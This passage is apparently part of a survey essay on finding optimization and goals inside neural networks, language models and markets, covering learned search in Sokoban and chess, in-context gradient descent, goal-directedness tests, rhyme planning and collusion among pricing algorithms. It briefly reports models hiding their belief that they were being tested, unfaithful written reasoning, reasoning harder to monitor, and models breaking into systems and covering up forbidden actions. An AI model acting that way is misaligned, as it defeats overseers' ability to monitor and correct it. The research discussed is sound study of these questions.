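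The paper presents this as a harmless difference between what the network values and what training rewarded. A more sceptical reading is also possible. The preference for short routes is a side effect of how the process runs, and the preference for reaching targets might be one too. The numbers that supposedly measure a route's value also make up the route itself. These numbers compete square by square, and the paper describes no step that scores one complete plan against another.

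The network therefore has a learned planner, which its behaviour alone could not have shown, but it is debatable whether it has an explicit objective. Retargeting the network, in Flint's sense, would be a good test. Backward routes begin at targets because certain kernels respond to the colour of a target. If a researcher changed only those kernels to respond to another kind of square, and the network then planned and carried out routes to that square, this would be strong evidence that those kernels represent the objective.

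The account also does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. The network suggests moves and the program explores what might follow. On its own, the network chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers and still plays well, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

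This network is a less clean test of learned search than the Sokoban network, because developers trained it to predict the results of searches run by an earlier version of the engine. But the training data contained only the results, and nobody built a search into the network itself.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. To see why the knight move is good, a player must notice the rook's move to h4. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activity for h4 affected its choice of the knight move.

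The researchers made a slightly altered version of each position, for example by adding or removing one piece. They picked alterations that changed the network's choice a lot but the weaker network's very little, because they expected simple rules to overlook such alterations. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activity at a single square with activity from the altered one. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

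Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the immediate one. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. When they blocked the signals about what the piece could do after the later move, they saw an effect at least that large in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

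A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles with one clear solution that the network had found. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternative lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth move in a line of play and, much more faintly, the seventh, counting both players' moves. The earlier study had reached the third. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good lines. Disrupting the activity at the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if it were weighing the two.

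However, the results depended heavily on the pattern of squares. The component that carries information back was most active when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved, and it mattered more when checkmate was near. It responded to similar patterns whether they came at the start of a line or several moves later, which suggests a reusable procedure, but the network may instead have learned a collection of common tactical patterns. Cruz does not claim to know which.

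### Finding the right move and playing another

A search inside a network does not always determine what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move the chess network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at some intermediate layer would have produced the correct move, but the final output was a different one.

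The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, even though it failed to solve them. The same later squares mattered, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Most of the solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, but the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. When given the positions after each move, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct one in 97% of cases.

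Sandmann and colleagues blame the lost solutions on a learned preference for safe play in the last layers. Changing the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In a separate set of puzzles, the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than remove an obstruction. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive network would do better at them anyway. But random changes helped much less, which supports the idea that caution was at least part of the problem.

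The researchers ran the search that would have supplied the training target for these positions, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so incorrect training targets don't explain the errors. More likely, the network learned a behavior that works in ordinary games and carried it over to rare positions where it doesn't work.

### Search or a large set of heuristics

Sceptics about learned search can argue that a network might get by with a huge number of heuristics, rules that link some feature of the position to a move. For example, a move that lets a knight attack two valuable pieces at once is usually good. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with many heuristics instead of learning a general method.

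The chess experiments rule out heuristics that ignore future moves, but not heuristics that take them into account. For example, a network could have memorized the pattern "sacrifice the knight if the pawn must take it and the rook can then reach the king." To use it, the network would need information about the rook's destination, so it would pass the probing and patching tests. Practical chess programs that search also use heuristics to decide which lines to examine and how good the resulting positions are. The disagreement is about whether the network generates several continuations, evaluates them and chooses a move based on the results.

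The most direct test for search would be to locate the values that the network assigns to two lines of play and lower only the preferred line's value. If the network is searching, it should switch to the other line while still representing the first. Cruz's experiment comes close, but disrupting a square may destroy the network's representation of the line, not just its value.

Another approach is to keep the rules and change everything that the heuristics might rely on. Chess960, for example, shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a different chess network, rated 2750 in standard chess, whose play falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. The drop suggests that the network does not search, but it is not decisive, because a search that relied on learned judgements of who is winning would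 also suffer if those judgements were wrong in unfamiliar positions. The Sokoban network did better on this kind of test. Once researchers had adapted its output to bigger boards, it solved some levels much larger than any in its training.

Researchers can also test whether accounting for a system's search improves predictions of what it does. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) takes the lines of play that language models write out while reasoning and compares predictions of their moves based on the whole tree of possibilities with predictions based only on simple features of each available move. It concludes that the models do not act on the deeper parts of their search. To make a similar comparison for the chess network, researchers would first have to extract a tree from its activity.

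The case for search is fairly strong in the Sokoban network, because researchers have traced the steps in its weights and can predict the effects of interfering with them. The chess network probably does some of both. If so, it is more useful to ask in which positions look-ahead decides the move than whether the network "is" a searcher. The lost solutions suggest that watching ordinary play is a poor way to find out.

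## Looking for optimization inside language models

A network that plays Sokoban or chess has to choose moves, so researchers know what a search inside it would be for. What a language model might optimize is less clear. Training adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, most of which came from people who were not playing a game. The model might run a small learning procedure on whatever it is reading, which would improve its predictions of the rest. It might also pursue goals, including any that a user assigns to it, whether or not it runs such a procedure.

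### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Nobody designed the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that training a transformer to predict sequences produces a second learning algorithm inside it. The paper calls this algorithm a mesa-optimizer and argues that it works by gradient descent, the same method engineers use to train networks. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the error, then adjusts every setting slightly to reduce the error.

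Suppose the input is 1, 2, 4 and the network has to predict the next number. It could assume that each number is *w* times the one before, and look for a *w* that fits the two pairs it has seen, (1, 2) and (2, 4). If the numbers so far are *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, the squared error is

*L*(*w*) = ½ Σ (*x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *w x*<sub>*i*</sub>)²,

where *i* runs from 1 to *t* − 1. The slope of this error is −Σ (*x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *w x*<sub>*i*</sub>) *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, which at *w* = 0 is just −Σ *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. One step of gradient descent from zero, with step size *η*, therefore gives *w* = *η* Σ *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. The prediction for the next number is then

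*w x*<sub>*t*</sub> = *η* Σ *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*t*</sub>).

With a step size of 0.1, *w* becomes 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and the prediction is 4, halfway between the starting prediction of 0 and the right answer of 8. A step size of 0.2 would give exactly 8.

A transformer moves information between positions in its input through attention layers. The current position produces a query, and each earlier position produces a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query by each key to see how well they match, then adds up the values, weighted by these products. In the simplest version, linear attention, the output is

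Σ value<sub>*i*</sub> × (key<sub>*i*</sub> × query).

If the query is *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, the keys are *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and the values are *η x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, this is the same formula as the prediction above. For sequences of vectors, *w* becomes a matrix and the products of keys and queries become dot products, but the derivation is otherwise the same. One layer of linear attention can therefore make the same prediction as one gradient step, without storing *w*.

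The algebra alone is weak evidence of optimization, because it works for any keys and values. Every linear attention layer makes the same prediction as a model trained for one gradient step on *some* data, much as every system maximizes some utility function. Stronger evidence would be that training produces layers whose keys and values are the actual inputs and targets.

### What the trained networks did

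Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each vector was a linear transformation of the one before. They gave networks with a single layer of linear attention each vector together with the previous one, as the derivation requires. These networks learned the one-step algorithm almost exactly, as both their weights and their predictions showed.

An ordinary transformer receives only one element at each position. The theory therefore predicts that an early layer will copy each element to the next position, so that one position can supply both the key and the value. Probes confirmed this by recovering the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output. As inputs grew longer, the deeper networks' error also fell in almost the same way as that of a more elaborate algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well rather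 than to imitate the networks.

Perhaps better evidence is a mistake that the trained networks shared with an ordinary least-squares calculation. The researchers gave the networks a new task, in which inputs and their labels alternated. A network that pairs every element with the next one will correctly pair each input with its label, but also wrongly pair each label with the following input. The networks' error rose briefly before it fell, and so did the error of the least-squares calculation, which used the same wrong pairs.

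Natural text differs greatly from these sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their explanation to the settings they considered, all of them synthetic, and the next word in a novel is rarely a linear function of the last. A rival explanation is the induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier point in the text resembling the present one and copies what came next, so that a second "Mrs" leads to "Dalloway" if the first one did. They credit earlier work with compelling evidence that the first part of this mechanism, a copying step, appears in language models at about the time they get better at learning from their input. Both explanations need that step first, so finding it does not show which one is correct.

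The explanations differ in what happens next. On the artificial tasks, looking up similar cases works badly when the vectors are long, while least squares still works well. Lookup may work much better on text, which repeats names and phrases word for word. Matching error curves are weaker evidence than matching weights, because two different algorithms that both predict nearly as well as possible will make similar errors. The case for gradient descent is therefore strong for one-layer networks, good for deeper ones trained on artificial data, and unproven for language models trained on natural text.

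Even if language models run gradient descent internally, that would not make them agents. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to a company's sales also minimizes squared error, but it does not try to raise sales or make them easier to predict. If a network's predictions began to influence the rest of the sequence, this procedure would keep fitting past elements, because it does not choose predictions for their effects. The one-layer version barely meets Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition of an optimizer, because it never calculates the error or compares one *w* with another. An AI agent could use such a procedure to learn how its environment works, but its goal would have to come from somewhere else.

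### Unable or unwilling

When a language model works as an agent, a user usually gives it a goal. If it does the job badly, it may have lacked the ability or it may not have used the ability it had. Scores such as maximum entropy goal-directedness can be low in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do:

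goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of capabilities − random).

Each term is an average level of performance. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that performs as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does not perform very well.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by 10%. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 17.5. Suppose a model's towers average 16 centimetres. If it can measure well enough to average 17, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. If 16 is the best it could have managed, its score is 1.

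Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build them while some actions went wrong and Wikipedia passages interrupted the work.

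None of the eight models tested in spring 2025 clearly made full use of its abilities on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking any more.

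The score measures something other than ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a configuration that someone else had chosen, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did not come close to using its full abilities.

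"Unwilling" may still be the wrong word, because a model that does each subtask well alone may try just as hard and still do worse when it has to handle several. Everitt and colleagues checked that the greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop, but combining subtasks could be hard for other reasons. They also point out that companies may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once could be pursuing brevity very effectively, but the score doesn't measure this because it covers only the goal in the instructions.

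### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for distractions of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model sees a text map of a grid and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. Its moves were less often optimal on larger grids and on grids with more walls. It always made an optimal move on grids without walls, but only two thirds of the time in mazes.

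If the model is heading for the goal, its success should depend on how hard the route is, not on the map's orientation. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes lengthens the shortest route or adds walls, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A model that had just learned to favour moving right, for example, would have done worse on some of the altered maps.

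They then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model collected it and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. Some would have gone that way by chance, so the key's influence accounts for less than the full 75%. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

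The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This could be a weak second goal or just a habit, and a score based only on reaching the goal square would count it as random error. One test would be to make the key harmful, for instance by having it end the game. If the model understood the new rule and went for the key anyway, that would point to a habit.

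The researchers also used probes to read the model's activity just before and just after it reasoned in writing about its next move. Before the reasoning, a probe could identify the contents of a square (such as a wall, the model's position or the goal) about 75% of the time. It placed the goal within about two squares of its true position even on the largest grids, but located walls much less precisely. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%.

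By contrast, a probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. For sequences of five or more moves, however, predictions from the activity before reasoning were more accurate. They got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, which is an easy standard to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the immediate decision. The model may also have less need to keep the layout in its latest activity, because it can look back at the map and its own written reasoning.

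On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe had decoded. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the probe was missing some of the model's information about the grid. More seriously, the researchers could not show that the model uses the information they decoded. They replaced its activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at the positions of the map itself or immediately before the move.

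### Planning a rhyme

Interventions have worked better on poetry. A writer who waits until the end of a line to think of a rhyme may find that none fits the sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a first line that ended with "grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

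To trace how it did this, they built a substitute network that imitates the model using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In one poem, a line about stacked boxes of books became one about shelves "vibrant and green".

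They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute network may have missed some of the plans.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide this kind of planning into forward planning, in which a model represents the later word in advance, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words before it. They tested 23 models that anyone can download. For each pair of rhymes, they separately averaged a model's activity over many first lines ending in each rhyme, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line.

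Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Steering could also change the middle of the line. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning without steering the model, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply the missing word. The model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards that rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with only a billion weights.

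Two other studies found weaker evidence of planning. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger models. But when they swapped this activity between poems, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) counts something as planning only if the same representation causes both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

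The disagreement may be partly about method. Steering can show that a model will follow a plan someone gives it, even if it would not have made one itself. Steering at the last word of the first line, as Maar and colleagues often did, might only change which sound the model tries to match at the end of the next line. This would change the rhyme without any planning, though it would not explain changes in the middle of the line. Some language models clearly prepare for words they have not yet written, but researchers have not settled how common this is. Planning one line ahead is weak evidence of any goal that lasts beyond the poem.

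### What models say about their goals

Asking a language model what it wants is much simpler than looking for optimization inside it, but the answer may be poor evidence of its goals. The model learned to write from text by people, who constantly describe their wishes and reasons, so the most likely continuation of a question about goals is the sort of answer that a person, or a robot in a story, would give. Companies then train their models further, which can include training them in how to describe themselves. If a model with the goal of helping people and a model with no such goal would both answer that they want to help, that answer is almost no evidence of whether a model has the goal.

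Models can also be wrong about how they do simpler things, such as arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the same features were active as before, and they don't use that method. The model had learned in training both how to add and how people explain addition, but nothing had forced its explanation to match its method.

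Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is more useful, because the answer can depend on it. But Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models that researchers had nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. Written reasoning can also leave things out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested but did not mention it.

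They found these cases by translating the model's activity into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The two copies are rewarded in training for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity. These descriptions are better evidence than the model's own account of itself. But the reward doesn't require them to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

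### How far full explanations have got

Researchers with a complete account of a model's mechanisms would not need to rely on the model's own statements. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues were far from having such an account. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could trace a plan through the weights from its first square to its last.

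Jack Lindsey, who led that work at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team had spent years trying to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year before Lindsey's update, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

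One of Lindsey's reasons is that the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have broken into real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

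Such an investigation requires much less than a full account of the network. If a model attacked a real company during a test, for example, investigators could look in its internal activity for signs that it believed the company was fictional. They could then change that activity and rerun the test to see whether the model still attacked.

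## Markets and pricing algorithms

Researchers can't copy a market, change one number inside it and run it again, as they can with a language model. But they can study its public record of prices. Treating the whole market as one well-informed trader works better for inferring what that trader believes than what it wants.

### A market that learns

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents amounts to a forecast of 60%. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which means staking the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If she gives the event probability *p* and the price is *m*, she stakes (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of her wealth on the event when *p* is higher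 than *m*, and (*m* − *p*)/*m* against it when *p* is lower.

In one model of a market where traders bet on an event, supply and demand provably balance when the price is the average of the probabilities traders give the event, weighted by wealth. Suppose Ann has $60 and gives the event a probability of 0.8, while Ben has $40 and gives it 0.3. The price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

| | Ann | Ben |
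| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction of wealth staked | (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1/2 | (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1/2 |
| Bet | $30 on the event | $20 against it |
| Shares | 50 at 60 cents | 50 at 40 cents |
| Wealth if the event happens | $80 | $20 |
| Wealth if it does not | $30 | $70 |

We can treat Ann's share of the wealth, 0.6, as the probability that her view of the event is right. To update this probability by Bayes' rule, we multiply it by the probability she gave to what happened and divide by the probability the market gave it. If the event happens, the result is 0.6 × 0.8/0.6 = 0.8, and if it doesn't, 0.6 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.3. These equal her shares of the wealth after the bet. If the event happens, the price for the next such event will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, even though neither trader has changed their mind.

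The market also forecasts almost as well as its best trader. A forecast's score is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. The market's total score never exceeds a trader's by more than ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the share of the wealth she started with. With 100 traders who start equally rich, that limit is 4.6, however many events they bet on. The limit holds because a trader's final share of the wealth is *w* × exp(market's total − her total), and a share cannot exceed 1.

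Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders whose beliefs never changed. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest traders were those who put its probability near two thirds. All the learning happened through shifts in wealth between traders. When traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price reacted too strongly to recent outcomes and never settled down.

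So this market has something that works like a belief, but it depends on how traders feel about risk as well as on what they think. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, consider traders whose caution about losing a given sum doesn't depend on how rich they are. The price is then a kind of geometric mean of their beliefs, with more weight given to less cautious traders. If Ann and Ben were equally cautious, the price would be about 57 cents. Wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so the better forecaster could gain money for years without making the price a more accurate forecast.

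Learning also doesn't imply a goal. A market price that forecasts an election well doesn't steer the election toward an outcome, just as the least-squares procedure inside a transformer doesn't steer the sequence it predicts.

### Adding up consumers

To infer a market's preferences, an observer could add up its members' purchases and check whether one consumer with a stable utility function would have bought the same goods. Even the combined purchases of two sensible people can fail this test. Suppose Clare and Dan each have £12 a week. Clare buys six loaves of bread and spends the rest on apples. Dan buys six apples first and spends the rest on bread.

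| Prices | Clare | Dan | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apples £1, loaves £2 | 6 loaves | 6 apples, 3 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |
| Apples £2, loaves £1 | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples | 9 apples, 6 loaves |

At the first prices, the pair spend £24 on 6 apples and 9 loaves, although 9 apples and 6 loaves would have cost £21. At the second prices, they buy 9 apples and 6 loaves, although the other basket would have cost £21. A single shopper who did this would have to prefer each basket to the other. An observer who took the intentional stance towards the pair would therefore conclude that the pair was irrational, even though each member is rational.

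In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the combined demand of rational people can lack nearly all the signs of a single rational consumer. Their theorem concerns people who pay for what they buy by selling things they own. If there are at least as many people as goods, the total they want to buy or sell at each set of prices can follow almost any pattern, however rational each person is. The total must still change smoothly with prices, depend only on relative prices, and balance in value, so that the group never plans to spend more than it earns.

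The theorem shows only what is possible, and real markets may behave differently. In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand is sure to look like one person's, regardless of who has the money. At any given prices, everyone, rich or poor, must spend an extra pound in the same way. Clare and Dan don't, so at the second set of prices, moving £2 from Clare to Dan would change their joint purchases to 8 apples and 8 loaves, although prices and total income are the same as before. Gorman's condition is hardly ever exactly true, but a one-consumer model can still predict fairly well when the condition is nearly true, as with the simulated countries that voted on pollution.

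### Nobody can exploit it, but does it want anything?

If a system preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had nothing left. Markets don't lose money this way, and a popular argument concludes that they must therefore have utility functions. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) argues that a system can avoid such cycles without having a utility function, because it may have no preference between some options.

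The 2023 sequel, *Why Not Subagents?*, describes John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, because one of them would object to any swap. If "no preference" meant that two toppings were equally good, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so they would have no reason to swap mushroom for pepperoni.

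In a market, Wentworth argues, the distribution of wealth has a similar effect. Two markets can have the same prices and still respond differently to the same offer, so an observer who sees only the prices cannot predict the response. In an example adapted from Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers, Bob spends two thirds of his on mushrooms, and a mushroom costs three peppers in both markets. An outsider offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, it refuses, because he would lose half his mushrooms, the good he values more.

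Soares replied that competent traders wouldn't settle for that outcome, and Wentworth came to agree. *Why Not Subagents?* says that the earlier essay was wrong because it allowed for trade but not contracts. Before any offers arrive, John can promise to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and David can promise to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. If they make each promise binding with a suitable probability, they will eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less. Both gain, and they now behave more like one person with one ranking. Members of a group have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the group maximizes a single utility function.

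The argument is informal, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists its gaps. The most serious one for markets is that John and David must agree on which offers are likely, but many people trade because they disagree about the future. The essay also points out that if real markets have no single utility function, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Few people seem to be doing this, so most markets probably fall short of being one agent. They could come closer if contracts became cheaper to write and enforce.

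### Random traders

A market can get goods to the people who value them most without skilful traders, so an observer can't infer skill from that result alone. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs had no memory or strategy, but the rules stopped them from buying above what a good was worth to them or selling below their cost. This constraint was enough to bring the market close to 100% efficiency, meaning it achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade.

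A market with two buyers and two sellers shows why. The good is worth £10 to one buyer and £5 to the other, and costs one seller £2 and the other £7. The largest possible gain is £8, when the £10 buyer trades with the £2 seller. At each step, a random buyer meets a random seller. The buyer bids a random amount from zero up to her value, the seller asks a random amount from his cost up to £10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The £10 buyer and the £2 seller are the most likely pair to agree, and they trade first about 60% of the time. Otherwise, the £10 buyer eventually trades with the £7 seller and the £5 buyer with the £2 seller, gaining £3 per trade, or £6 in total. Average efficiency is therefore about 90%, and it never falls below 75%.

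Skilful traders are not needed to explain such a result, but the market as a whole is still an optimizer in the broad sense, because it pushes goods towards the people who value them most. If the sellers' costs changed, the random traders would soon arrive at a different allocation that suited the new costs. The search comes from the market's rules, which block any deal that loses money and let traders keep trying until they find a deal.

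The details of those rules matter. In the example, traders can make new random offers for as long as they like. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes a similar assumption from Gode and Sunder's model and finds that the ban on losing trades no longer guarantees efficiency. Learning by the traders then improves efficiency a great deal, whereas it slightly reduces efficiency in the original model. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) concludes from such simulations that some market outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are and others largely do not. An observer needs to know which kind of outcome she is looking at before she infers anything about the traders.

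### Programs that learn to charge more

High prices, by contrast, suggest that sellers have stopped competing. Sellers who agree to keep prices up are colluding, which is usually illegal, but sellers can sometimes keep prices up without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether simple learning programs would do this on their own.

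The simulated market has two sellers, each with a program that sets its price. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller set the most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. In each period, each program chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, based only on the two prices charged in the previous period.

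The programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a row for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each price it could charge now. An entry estimates the total profit that will follow, with profit one period later counting for 95% as much. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best entry in the next row).

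At first the programs choose prices at random, then increasingly choose the price with the highest entry. They can't send messages, and nobody tells them anything about the market or collusion.

Nearly all the pairs stabilized after hundreds of thousands of periods or more. Across 1,000 runs with these settings, profits averaged 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

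### The forced price cut

For economists, collusion requires a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting. Calvano and colleagues therefore did not regard high prices alone as proof of collusion. Earlier researchers had found high prices among programs that had no memory and optimized only for immediate profit. Such programs can't respond to a rival's price cut or be deterred by the prospect of a response, so they must have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more.

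As a first check, Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, and the extra profit almost vanished. When they instead made the programs short-sighted, so that profit one period later counted for only 35% as much, the extra profit fell from 85% to 16%. Most of the remaining 16% could come from the limited choice of prices.

They then took pairs of trained programs and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, it dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Over the next five to seven periods, both prices usually returned to where they had started. In over 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more profit later than it gained at first.

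Forcing a program to cut its price gives better evidence than high prices alone because the two explanations for high prices predict different results. If the program keeps its price high only because it never learned that cutting pays, the forced cut should raise its profit. If it keeps its price high because of how its rival would respond, the forced cut should lose money, and it did. When the forced cut was small, both programs priced below it in the next period before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system returning mechanically to its earlier prices would be unlikely to do that.

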